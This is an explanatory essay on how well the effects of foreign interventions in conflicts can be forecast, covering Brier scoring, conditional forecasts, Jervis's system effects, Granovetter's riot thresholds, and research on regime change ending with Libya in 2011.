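# Predicting the effects of intervening in foreign conflicts

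## What an intervention is and what a forecast of its effects must say

When states and international organisations intervene in other countries' conflicts, the results often differ from what they expected. Some of the largest results appear years later in a different country. In 1992 and 1993, for example, Russian military intelligence helped recruit, arm and organise volunteers from the North Caucasus, who fought beside Abkhaz separatists against Georgia. When Russia went to war in Chechnya in 1994, many of the same men fought against it.

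### Forms of intervention

An intervention is a deliberate act by an outside state or body to change the course or outcome of a conflict in another country. The outsider may use its own armed forces. The most extreme form of this is foreign-imposed regime change, in which an outside state removes a country's government, openly or covertly. The outsider may instead support one side with money, weapons or training, which can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. It may also act less directly through economic measures such as sanctions, food aid, and rules on what companies may buy from a war zone.

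Peacekeeping is harder to classify. According to Peace Science Digest, which summarises research on conflict, United Nations missions were originally impartial. They stood between the two sides with their consent and used force only in self-defence. Newer "robust" mandates also let peacekeepers fight to protect civilians, get aid through, or support the authority of the state. A mission that supports the state's authority in a civil war has more or less taken the government's side.

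Researchers define military intervention in different ways, so their counts differ. Kisangani and Pickering (2008), in *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005*, counted 447 cases in which the regular forces of one country moved or fired into another over a political dispute. They recorded whether each intervener acted for the government, against it, or against a third party inside its borders, and how far the intervention went, from an evacuation to bombing. The motives they list include protecting a minority, chasing rebels across a border, seizing territory and delivering humanitarian aid. Their definition includes a brief evacuation but excludes ten years of weapons shipments. Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, combined several definitions and found almost 400 military interventions by the United States alone between 1776 and 2019, half of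 them since 1950. The leading earlier dataset contains about half as many cases. Anyone who claims that interventions usually fail, or usually work, should therefore specify which cases they counted.

### Why results differ from aims

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has consequences that the people acting did not anticipate. His question covered all social action, but he thought formal organisations were a better place to study it because they usually state their purposes, which can then be compared with the results. Governments also restate their purposes afterwards, and Merton noted a similar difficulty, that people sometimes claim after seeing a result that they had intended it all along. He named five sources of unanticipated consequences. The foreign policy examples below are not his.

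- Ignorance: the people acting lack knowledge that bears on the result. In the autumn of 1950 American commanders in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border without knowing that large Chinese armies had already crossed it.
- Error: they misjudge what they do know, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. The CIA drew on its 1954 coup in Guatemala when it planned the 1961 landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs.
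- Immediate interest: they want the intended result so badly that they do not look past it. The United States armed Afghan guerrillas in the 1980s to hurt the Soviet army, and gave little thought to what those groups would do once the Soviet army had left.
- Basic values: a principle seems to require the action, and so its consequences hardly enter into the choice. Mediators who saw a vote as the rightful end to a civil war built one into Angola's 1991 peace agreement; the losing side rejected the result in 1992 and the war resumed.
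- Self-defeating prediction: people learn of a prediction, act on it, and thereby make it false. In 1961 Britain expected Iraq to invade Kuwait and landed troops there. No invasion came, and nobody can be sure whether the prediction was wrong or the troops made it wrong.

Better information would help with ignorance and with some kinds of error. It would help much less when immediate interest or basic values keep people from considering the consequences. In a self-defeating prediction, the forecast is itself one of the causes of what happens. This is a case of feedback, a process in which an effect acts back on its own cause and strengthens or weakens it. Feedback is common in a complex system, a set of interacting parts in which a change to one alters the others. Nobody can predict how such a system will behave by studying its parts separately. The political scientist Robert Jervis based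 a general account of international politics on this idea.

Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences must be bad. An intervention can have benefits that nobody planned, and these get less attention than the disasters.

### Unintended, unforeseen and unforeseeable

The difference between unintended and unforeseen effects is important here, though writers on policy often treat the two words as synonyms, as Merton did in his later work. An unintended effect is one the intervener did not aim at, whether or not anyone expected it. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows about its side effects and accepts them without aiming at them, and a commander who bombs a barracks in the middle of a town may likewise expect civilian deaths without wanting them. An unforeseen effect is one that the people who made the decision did not expect, though others may have expected it and told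 them so. An effect is unforeseeable only if nobody could have expected it on the evidence available at the time.

Two accounts of the American war in Vietnam disagree about whether presidents needed better forecasts or already had them. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. described a quagmire that the United States entered through a series of small decisions, each expected to bring the success that the last had not. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on Vietnam in the Defense Department, replied in 1972 that military and civilian specialists had given successive presidents detailed warnings of the outcome. He thought the presidents went ahead because the alternatives looked worse in the short run.

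Peacekeeping has likewise had some effects that could reasonably have been expected and others that could not. ACCORD's *Unintended Consequences of Peacekeeping Operations* covers both kinds in describing how missions affect local women, the host country's economy and the countries that send troops.

The case for humility about intervention therefore depends on the kind of effect in question. If a government foresaw a harm and accepted it, humility about forecasting would not have prevented it, and the argument is about values and responsibility. If the leaders did not expect an effect but their own regional specialists did, the fault lies in how the government collects and uses advice, and a better procedure might have caught it. Only effects that nobody could have expected support the strong claim that foresight is too weak to rely on. That claim also applies to staying out of a war, since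 doing so has consequences that nobody can foresee.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an effect was foreseen. Someone has nearly always predicted a disaster, because so many people predict so many things. A warning is better evidence of foresight if its author wrote it down beforehand and if the author's other warnings mostly came true. Foresight is also a matter of degree. An adviser who put the chance of a civil war at 10 percent did in some sense foresee it, but also expected it not to happen, so judging how well someone foresaw an effect requires probabilities.

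### Probabilities and how to score them

Officials have often preferred to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess the plan. The chiefs agreed among themselves that the probability of success was about 30 percent, but wrote to the president that the plan had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

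An event forecast avoids this by giving a numerical probability that something will happen by a certain date. The event must be defined carefully. A good example is Good Judgment Open's *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2026), which opened to users of a public forecasting site in January 2026 and concerns a strike on Iran before 26 December of that year. Cyberattacks alone and CIA actions do not count. The strike can come from anywhere and use any weapon, as long as the weapon detonates on or over Iranian territory, and credible press reports are enough evidence. At one point the site's users put the probability at 75 percent.

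One outcome cannot show whether 75 percent was a good forecast. As Friedman and colleagues point out, if an analyst gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning and the candidate loses, the analyst may have judged badly or may just have had bad luck. With many forecasts, one can check whether the things an analyst called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time.

The usual score for a set of forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give weather forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. To compute the Brier score, take each forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong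 scores 1, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its absence, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large.)

Friedman and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. The forecast scores (0.60 − 1)², or 0.16, if he loses it by then and (0.60 − 0)², or 0.36, if he doesn't, and lower scores are better. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the forecast scored 0.36. The same forecast with a deadline at the end of 2024 would have scored 0.16.

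The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. Suppose that an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Lower scores are better, and the forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability, and it is largest when *p* is one half.

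A score also needs something to compare it with, and the natural choice is the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. In Brier's illustration it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best to say 30 percent every time, which scores 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, so they showed some skill. In practice the forecaster does not know the 30 percent in advance and has to estimate it from past records, but a guess of 20 percent would still have scored 0.22, nearly as good as the exact rate.

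It is clear enough which past cases are comparable when forecasting rain, but not when forecasting the effects of intervening in a war. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) set out the old dispute over whether unique events can have probabilities. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes doubted it. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, so any probability depends on the choice of reference class, the group of past cases treated as similar. A forecaster who wants a base rate for an air campaign against a government could start from all 447 of Kisangani and Pickering's interventions, only those against governments, or only those that involved bombing. Each choice gives a different base rate. Cases in the narrower groups resemble the one at hand more closely, but there are fewer of them to learn from.

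### Forecasting an effect

Someone deciding whether to intervene needs more than an event forecast. Suppose a government is considering sending troops into a civil war. An adviser estimates that the war will still be going on in two years with probability 0.40 if the troops go and 0.55 if they stay home. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if the government takes a stated action. The forecast effect of the intervention is the difference between them, a fall of 15 percentage points.

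Suppose the government now sends the troops. The 0.40 forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16 if the war has ended two years later, and 0.36 if it has not. The 0.55 forecast can never be scored, because it was about the counterfactual, what would have happened if the government had not sent the troops, and nobody can observe that.

A second adviser might also put the chance of a long war at 0.40 with the troops, but at 0.25 without them, implying that the intervention makes a long war more likely by 15 percentage points. The two advisers disagree about whether the government should act, yet once it has acted they receive the same score. A hundred more cases would not show which adviser is right if governments intervened in every one. Cases where governments stay out help, but governments choose where to intervene, so the two groups of countries differ from the start. This selection effect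 can make the comparison misleading.

Real forecasting platforms have the same problem. Metaculus' *Israel Deadly Attack on Iran Before 2024?* was half of a linked pair of questions. Forecasters put the probability of a war between the United States and Iran before 2025 at 15 percent if Israel made a deadly attack on Iran before 2024, and at 2 percent if it did not. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, only the branch that matches what happened is scored. The attack question resolved as "no", so Metaculus annulled the 15 percent branch. There was no war before 2025 either, so the 2 percent forecast did very well. The 15 percent forecast, surely of more interest to anyone worried about such an attack, remains untested.

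The gap of 13 points also doesn't measure what an Israeli attack would have caused. Metaculus tells its question writers that two events may be correlated because one leads to the other or because a third factor drives both. For example, a worsening crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would have made both an Israeli attack and an American war more likely, even if the attack did nothing to cause the war. News of an attack is therefore also evidence about the conditions that preceded it. A government deciding whether to attack needs to know what its decision would change.

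The forecast "Intervention will destabilise the region" is hard to deny, but it is too vague to score. A usable forecast specifies the outcome, the time horizon, the countries counted and the alternative action with which intervention is being compared.

The outcome and the horizon are the easier parts to specify, as the question about strikes on Iran shows. A forecast must also specify which countries it counts, because of spillover, an effect of a conflict or an intervention on a country other than the one where it took place. Good Judgment Open's *Before 26 December 2026, will Iran's national military forces attempt to execute* (2026) specifies the territory of the six Arab states of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Leaving out the neighbours can change a conclusion. Suppose that the intervention in the example lowers the probability of continued war in the target country from 0.55 to 0.40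 but raises the probability of a new war next door from 0.05 to 0.20. The intervention looks like a success if only the target country is counted, but the expected number of wars across both countries is 0.60 with or without it.

People most often forget to specify the alternative action, perhaps because "doing nothing" seems to need no description. But governments rarely do nothing. They may keep existing sanctions in place, pay for mediation, or send weapons instead of troops. If mediation alone would bring the probability of continued war down to 0.42, sending troops lowers that probability by 15 points compared with staying out but only 2 points compared with mediation. Both figures are correct, so an advocate can cite whichever suits their case.

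With these details, the adviser's forecast might read: "If we send troops by June, the probability that fighting kills at least 1,000 people in this country or any country on its borders during the second year from now is 0.40; if we keep the present arms embargo and pay for mediation, it is 0.42." This forecast doesn't cover who governs afterwards or what happens in the tenth year, so a government that cares about those things has to ask for separate forecasts of them.

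## Why complex political systems are hard to model

An adviser who compares sending troops with paying for mediation must have some model, if only a rough mental one, of how each would change the war. Robert Jervis's *System Effects* (1997) explains why such models often fail. *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* (Monteiro, 2012) sums up the book's argument with the saying that "we can never do merely one thing."

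### How actions spread through a system

Many effects are indirect or delayed. Jervis gives an example from the Second World War, when small groups of American aircraft flew over Hiroshima to train their crews for the atomic bombing. The flights unintentionally got people in the city used to air raid warnings that no raid followed, so fewer of them took cover on 6 August 1945. Indirect effects can also reach distant countries. Discussing the book in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Jervis's colleague Jack Snyder pointed to Russia's stalled invasion of Ukraine, which worsened inflation in the United States and brought parts of Africa close to starvation.

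Relations between two states also depend on their relations with others. In 1971 India and the Soviet Union formed a closer alliance, and China and Pakistan became friendlier too, an example Page repeats in his 1998 review of *System Effects*. China had reason to worry about the alliance because it had fought India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969, and Pakistan had fought India in 1965. Four states form six pairs, and ten states form 45. An outsider who arms one of the ten may affect relations within any of the 45 pairs, including pairs the outsider never considered.

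Feedback can damp a change (negative feedback) or amplify it (positive feedback). Jervis's example of negative feedback is the balance of power, in which states combine against one that becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, as European states eventually did against Napoleon. His examples of positive feedback include the domino theory, which held that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would be more likely to follow. But feedback alone does not make a system hard to predict, since, as Page points out, anyone can say which domino in a row will fall next.

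In a nonlinear system, the size of an effect is not proportional to the size of its cause. The nuclear arms race, which Jervis wrote about extensively, was nonlinear in this way. The first weapons that could survive a surprise attack and strike back made an enormous difference because they made attacking close to suicidal, but adding thousands more made very little difference. The two arsenals together also had an effect that neither would have had alone. Cynthia Roberts, another contributor to the H-Diplo collection, recalls Jervis's point that once both sides could retaliate, nuclear war became less likely but smaller provocations became safer.

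People also anticipate one another's actions. If leaders believe the domino theory, that a retreat in one place will invite attacks elsewhere, they will act more firmly elsewhere after retreating. The attacks may then never come, and the theory will look false because leaders believed it. Monteiro describes this "domino theory paradox" as a reason the theory is so hard to test. Jervis gives the example of Laos, where President Kennedy accepted a compromise in 1962 instead of fighting for a friendly government. The compromise gave Kennedy more reason to stand firm in Vietnam, so it may have helped bring about the larger war there.

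Page distinguishes difficult problems from complex ones. Designing an efficient engine is difficult because many variables interact, but the engine does not adjust to the designer's plans. In a complex setting, each person's choices change what the others stand to gain, and nobody fully understands the resulting behaviour. People who notice a pattern can exploit it, which may make the pattern disappear.

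*The Dual-System Problem in Complex Conflicts* (Robert Lamb and Melissa Gregg, U.S. Army War College, 2018) argues that the intervening government is a complex system too. Departments, armed services, contractors and allies carry out a leader's decision, and their actions can differ greatly from what the leader intended. The results of those actions then depend on the conflict itself. Suppose officials carry out a plan as intended with probability 0.7, and the plan works with probability 0.5 when they do. The chance of success is then 0.35, ignoring the chance that a botched version works anyway, but an adviser who has studied only the foreign country would estimate 0.5.

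### Two crowds that look the same

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how small a difference can decide an outcome. In one example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

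If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks the window. But nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot stops at one person.

An observer would find it very hard to tell the crowds apart beforehand, because 99 of the 100 people are the same in both and the average threshold is 49.5 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other. Afterwards, the observer would probably describe them quite differently. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in one case, and a lone troublemaker watched by respectable citizens in the other.

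The model can also show what happens when an outsider intervenes. Suppose a foreign agent joins each crowd and starts rioting at once. In the original crowd this makes no difference, since all 100 people would have rioted anyway. In the altered crowd the agent and the person with threshold 0 make two rioters, which brings in both people with a threshold of 2 and soon everyone else, so the agent adds 99 local rioters. Someone who relied on the crowds' similarity to predict the second result from the first would be badly wrong.

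### Missing data, wrong models and randomness

A forecaster might mispredict what the altered crowd will do because of missing data. Without knowing every threshold, the forecaster can't tell that no one has a threshold of 1, and a survey of 99 of the 100 people could still miss the person whose threshold changes the outcome. Data are harder to get in a real conflict, because people who are thinking of joining a rebellion have good reasons to lie about it.

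The forecaster might instead have the wrong model. Someone who knew all 100 thresholds but believed that their average determines the size of a riot would predict nearly the same outcome for both crowds. More data would not help until the forecaster changed the model.

The remaining source of error is randomness. Suppose the person with threshold 1 in the original crowd leaves early half the time, for reasons nobody can know in advance. Even a forecaster with perfect data and the right model can then only give a full riot a probability of 50 percent, so the expected Brier score can be no better than 0.25. The same limit applies whether the early departure is truly random or has causes too small for anyone to trace.

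Intelligence work can supply missing data and research can improve a model, but neither can remove randomness. A government deciding how much to spend on better forecasts would therefore like to know how much of its forecasting error comes from missing data, from flaws in the model, and from randomness.

### Measuring the limit

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied this problem on Twitter. They tried to predict how many times users would share a post, and chose Twitter because it offers far more data than most of social life. They measured success with *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for:

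*R*² = 1 − (average variance among posts with the same starting conditions) ÷ (variance among all posts)

*R*² ranges from 0, if the starting conditions make no difference to how well a post does, to 1, if they fully determine it.

The researchers collected 852 million posts from February 2015, written by about 51 million users, with links to 100 popular English-language websites. They counted shares until the end of March. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of posts and tested them on the last week, using only information available before each post went out.

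Facts about the content, such as its topic and how well the same link had done before, gave an *R*² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often other users had shared that user's earlier posts raised *R*² to 0.42, and to 0.48 on a smaller set of 183 million posts with complete information. That fact alone did almost as well as everything else combined.

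More than half of the variation remained unexplained, but this does not prove that it was random, because some unrecorded fact might have explained more of it. So Martin and colleagues also simulated a network of 7 million users, in which they knew exactly how infectious each post was. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of starting user and infectiousness, 8 billion in all. If the same post from the same user spread further in one run than in another, the cause could only be chance.

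With perfect knowledge and equally infectious posts, the highest possible *R*² was about 0.93 at realistic settings. When infectiousness varied by just 15 percent from post to post, the maximum fell to 0.60, probably because variation produces some very infectious posts, which spread further and more erratically. Errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered *R*². In one set of simulations, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error rose from 20 to 30 percent.

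The ceilings are strong evidence because no method could beat them within the simulation. But they depend on how the simulation works, and the researchers accept that a more realistic network might have different ceilings. They also expect prediction to be at least as hard in other social settings, where data are scarcer. This seems right about the accuracy forecasters will achieve in practice, but wars may still be less random than online fads, since terrain, money and the size of armies may constrain a war's outcome more than anything constrains a post's popularity.

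Accuracy also depends on which question is asked. Fewer than 3 percent of the posts were shared by ten or more users, so anyone who answered "fewer than ten" every time would have been right more than 97 percent of the time. Someone who always predicted that a country would not have a coup would usually be right too, because most countries avoid coups in most years. Forecasts improve a great deal once a post has begun to spread, because what is popular today tends to be popular tomorrow. Martin and colleagues left such forecasts out because they come too late to help anyone decide what to post. A government has the same difficulty, since the first month of a war may reveal a lot about the second year, but only after the government has sent troops.

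*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the limits of prediction across many fields. It attributes unpredictability partly to chaotic dynamics, in which tiny errors grow with time, so short-range forecasts can work while long-range ones fail. It also points to interactions that may amplify or mute a stimulus, so researchers can learn how a system usually responds and still be unable to predict its response to a particular stimulus. If conflicts have both properties, forecasts will get worse the further ahead they look, and a forecast about a single intervention may be poor even at short range.

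The review recommends comparing the best accuracy so far with the estimated ceiling on accuracy before paying for better methods, because the money is wasted if the gap is small. This advice is good but hard to follow for wars. Nobody can run the same war 1,000 times, so any estimate of the ceiling has to come from a model of the war, which may be wrong.

### The exchange in *Critical Review*

In 2012 *Critical Review* published a set of articles on *System Effects*, including a new one by Jervis, who had become somewhat more doubtful about prediction. GeoVane's *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* (2023) quotes him as saying that his approach had "an ambiguous stance towards prediction". He wrote that when nobody can foresee what will happen, "perhaps it is better not to try", and he thought that being realistic about the limits of knowledge could leave people freer to act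 on their ideals.

The argument that a war's consequences are unknowable could support either restraint or intervention, although people usually cite complexity as a reason for restraint. A leader who accepts the argument might stay out of the war, or might go in because the cause is just. Going in for that reason is an example of what Merton called basic values.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, and the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Richard Herrmann replied in the same issue. They argued that system effects still leave some outcomes predictable, and that understanding these effects can make more outcomes predictable. They advised forecasters to work on moderately difficult questions, where the probability beforehand is between 10 and 90 percent.

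Part of the disagreement is about why prediction is difficult. Collins, in *Why prediction is pointless*, describes Tetlock's distinction between sceptics who think the world is unpredictable and sceptics who think the human mind is bad at finding the patterns that exist. Jervis had reasons of both kinds, since he became known for research on how leaders misread one another. Training and simple statistical rules might reduce errors of judgement but would not make the world more predictable, and Tetlock accepts that this sets a limit. In a 2015 master class published by Edge, he said that forecasters found it very hard to do appreciably better than chance on questions looking about five years ahead, and that those who managed it did no better than simple extrapolation.

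Nobody in this debate thinks that everything is unpredictable. Even radical sceptics, as Collins notes, concede that it took no expertise to know that war would not break out in Scandinavia in the 1990s. A government needs to know whether the things that can be predicted include anything useful to it. Events with a probability between 10 and 90 percent are a sensible place to look for forecasting skill, but many of the disasters that an intervener should worry about start out below 10 percent. In early 2011, few people would have put the chance of a rebellion and a coup in Mali within a year or so of an air campaign in Libya much above that. A forecaster could do very well on questions in the 10 to 90 percent range and still be of little help with that one.

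### From "complex" to "unpredictable"

The argument from complexity overstates how unpredictable complex systems are. It holds that because conflicts are complex systems, and nobody can predict what an action will do in a complex system, nobody can predict what an intervention will do.

A complex system can have stable averages. Martin and colleagues mention an earlier Twitter model whose predictions were almost perfect on average, with an *R*² of 0.98, but had an *R*² of only 0.34 for individual posts. Granovetter's crowds could behave the same way. Suppose 1,000 towns each have the original crowd, and in each town the person with threshold 1 leaves early with probability one half. Nobody can predict which towns will have a full riot, but the number that do will almost always be between 450 and 550.

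Monteiro defends the study of interventions by arguing, roughly, that researchers can still ask whether an action makes a given result more likely on average, even if it also has effects that nobody predicts. He also warns that the best methods for finding averages are poorly suited to studying system effects. An experiment changes one thing and holds everything else fixed, while in a system a change to one thing changes the others.

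Averages have other weaknesses. The range of 450 to 550 depends on the towns not affecting one another. If news of a riot in one town persuades people elsewhere to stay in the square, the towns will tend to riot together or not at all, and the total could be close to 0 or 1,000. An average can also shift once people learn what to expect, as with leaders who believe in the domino theory. And an average is more useful to an organisation that sends out many missions than to a president who will fight one war, though the president may have no better guide.

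Complexity can also make an action matter less than people expect. Xu and colleagues note that large differences in a complex system's inputs may lead to nearly identical results. In Granovetter's original crowd, a small change can alter the outcome because exactly one person has each threshold. If 20 people had a threshold of 0 and the other 80 had thresholds between 1 and 20, everyone would riot, and raising any one person's threshold by one would change nothing. When an action has little effect in international politics, the reason is often that other states counter it. If a government arms one side in a civil war, a rival may arm the other, leaving the balance between the two sides about where it was.

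In *Military Strategy in a Complex World*, Albino, Friedman and colleagues (2016) sort opponents by how they respond to attack. Fragile ones break, robust ones keep most of their strength, and some grow stronger, for instance because the attack brings in recruits. The researchers think military planners tend to assume, without saying so, that opponents are fragile. If an opponent is robust, a forecast that an attack will change little could be accurate.

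A policy can also backfire in a system that isn't complex. A critical review of *System Effects* from an economist's point of view objects that many of the counterproductive policies Jervis describes could occur in a system where every relationship is linear. Suppose that every 1,000 foreign troops kill or capture 200 rebels a year, but anger enough people to bring in 300 recruits. The rebels then gain 100 fighters a year for every 1,000 troops, whether the government sends 2,000 or 20,000. Anyone who knew both numbers could predict this, but a general who counted only the rebels killed or captured would be surprised. Many bad surprises may be of this kind, and the way to avoid them is to count the indirect effects.

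Jervis thought sensible action was still possible in complex systems. He advised people to approach some goals indirectly, or to pair an action with a second one that blocks the expected reaction. One of his examples is President Truman, who dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War but then adopted policies the general had favoured. Page objects that this advice assumes people know what will happen next, which Jervis denies throughout his book. Snyder adds in the H-Diplo collection that the two actions often have to be taken at the same time, because once a government sees the reaction, it may be too late to stop it. A government that follows Jervis's advice therefore has to be able to predict at least the main reaction to its actions.

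## Removing a government: state collapse and effects on neighbours

An outside state that removes a government needs to predict how the people who lose power and the people who hope to take it will react, and many of them are armed. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2021) studied about 120 foreign-imposed regime changes between 1816 and 2008. He found that they made civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and did not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and the target country.

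### How removing a ruler leads to violence

Downes's explanation is partly that a defeated ruler's soldiers often go home with their weapons instead of surrendering. They have lost their pay and may fear revenge, so anyone starting a rebellion can recruit men who already know how to fight. The new government has no reliable army to stop the rebels. American administrators made this problem worse in Iraq in 2003 by formally dissolving an army that had mostly gone home already.

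Groups that the old ruler kept out of power also organise, and several of them may want to control the capital. No group can trust a rival's promise to share power when there are no courts or police to enforce it, so each has a reason to keep its fighters.

Downes also argues that a leader installed by foreigners has to satisfy both the foreign patron and the public at home, who often want opposite things. Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in Congo in 1997. Rwanda wanted to keep troops and influence there, and many Congolese resented both. In July 1998 Kabila ordered the Rwandan troops out, and within weeks Rwanda and Uganda were backing a new rebellion against him.

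Some regime changes replace only the leader, some also build new institutions, and some restore an earlier government. Downes found that replacing only the leader was especially likely to end badly. This fits his argument about divided loyalties, because a leader installed without new institutions depends heavily on the intervening state, while a restored government usually has supporters of its own.

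### The statistical record

In Bunk's 2011 essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes reports that more than 40 percent of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. At roughly the average rate for the second half of the twentieth century, 2 percent a year, a country would have about an 18 percent chance of a new civil war over ten years. Some of the wars Downes counts were part of the removal itself. After a Romanian invasion unseated Hungary's communist government in 1919, Miklós Horthy's "White Terror" killed roughly 5,000 supposed communists and their supporters.

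Peic and Reiter (2011), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, argued that regime change leads to civil war when it damages the state's practical ability to police, tax and govern its territory (its "infrastructural power"), and when it changes institutions as well as the leader. Using a statistical model designed for rare outcomes, they found that regime change almost never caused a civil war unless it came with both an interstate war and a change of institutions, and even then civil war did not always follow. According to E-International Relations, an academic website, regime change after an interstate war made the start of a civil war eight times more likely, which would raise a risk of 1 percent a year to about 8 percent.

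The two studies seem to disagree about replacing only the leader. Downes found it especially dangerous, while Peic and Reiter found that it hardly raised the risk of civil war. This may be partly because Downes's sample starts a century earlier and his conclusion covers several bad outcomes besides civil war. There are also few civil wars after regime changes to study, so classifying a handful differently could change the result. Neither study is a reliable basis for arguing that removing a ruler is safe as long as the institutions stay in place.

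The evidence on democracy is clearer. In *Forced to Be Free* (2013), Monten and Downes examined 70 regime changes from the twentieth century and found that sponsoring elections and similar reforms was not enough to make a country democratic. Democracy was more likely to follow where the country was economically developed and fairly homogeneous and had some earlier experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan, which optimists often cite, were industrial countries that had held competitive elections in the 1920s. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Monten and Downes write that weak and poor states look like the easiest targets for regime change but are the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

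These studies mainly follow what happens after a government falls, but many attempts to remove one fail. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, told the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she had found 64 covert American attempts between 1947 and 1989, of which 25 brought American-backed forces to power and 39 failed. War on the Rocks (2019), citing her book, reports that most of the operations did not stay secret and many caused "blowback in unanticipated ways".

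O'Rourke's 39 percent success rate does not measure what the new governments did or how long they lasted. By her standard the 1954 coup in Guatemala succeeded, although the president it installed was assassinated in 1957 and a 36-year civil war began in 1960. The rate could also be somewhat wrong, because O'Rourke included only attempts she could document with at least three primary sources, and she thinks she missed some. The best-hidden operations are probably missing, and nobody knows how many of them succeeded.

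### Whether regime change caused the civil wars

Interveners often choose countries that are already in trouble, so some of the civil wars that followed regime change would have happened anyway. Peic and Reiter deal with this selection effect by using many control variables, but these only help with measured differences. Monten and Downes criticised earlier work for neglecting the problem, and compared countries that had a regime change with similar ones that did not.

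Downes goes further in his book. He uses matching, which pairs each country that had a regime change with one that was similar beforehand but did not have one. He also compares successful attempts with failed ones, which is more persuasive because an outsider wanted to remove the government in both groups. This comparison is still imperfect because governments that survive an attempt may have been stronger to begin with, and strong governments are less likely to face civil wars. O'Rourke's success rate shows that most covert attempts failed, but without a comparison group it can't show what would have happened to the 64 targets if the United States had left them alone.

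Adding more controls can make an estimate worse. In a review of *Catastrophic Success*, James Lee Ray of Vanderbilt University wrote that Downes should have chosen his control variables more carefully and left out intervening variables, meaning things that regime change itself alters. If regime change causes civil war by wrecking the economy, for example, a researcher who compares only countries with equally wrecked economies will find little effect, because the comparison leaves out the harm done through the economy. Controlling for such variables would usually make regime change look less dangerous than it is.

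The evidence that regime change raises the risk of civil war is fairly good, but estimates of the size of the increase are rough. The Cato Institute's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* concludes more broadly from this literature that regime change by force rarely achieves specific goals such as better relations between states. Cato is generally sceptical of military intervention, but here it relies on academic work that others can check.

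All four samples end before 2011, so none includes that year's intervention in Libya. Libya fits the studies of civil war onset badly in one respect, because fighting had already started when the outsiders intervened.

### Libya from the UN vote to Gaddafi's death

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in Benghazi, the country's second-largest city, on 15 February 2011. Within days rebels held much of the east. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on 26 February and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. On 17 March, as government forces advanced on Benghazi, the Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. French, American and British forces attacked two days later, and NATO took command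 of the whole operation at the end of March.

The evidence that the air campaign led to Gaddafi's fall is very strong. Government forces had retaken most of the country by mid-March, and the rebels were retreating. The air strikes destroyed government tanks and artillery outside Benghazi, and the rebels resumed their attack. Qatar sent them weapons, trainers and hundreds of soldiers. The rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy leaving the city of Sirte, and rebels caught Gaddafi and killed him.

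In the best-known defence of the intervention, *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya*, Jeangène Vilmer (2016) argues that the Libyan state was already collapsing because of the uprising and that the intervention only hastened the process. (He was an adviser at the French foreign ministry, and France had pushed hard for the intervention.) But he also thinks that without the intervention Gaddafi would most probably still have been in power in 2016, in a country at war. If so, the intervention did more than hasten the government's fall, though a long civil war might have destroyed much of the state even without it.

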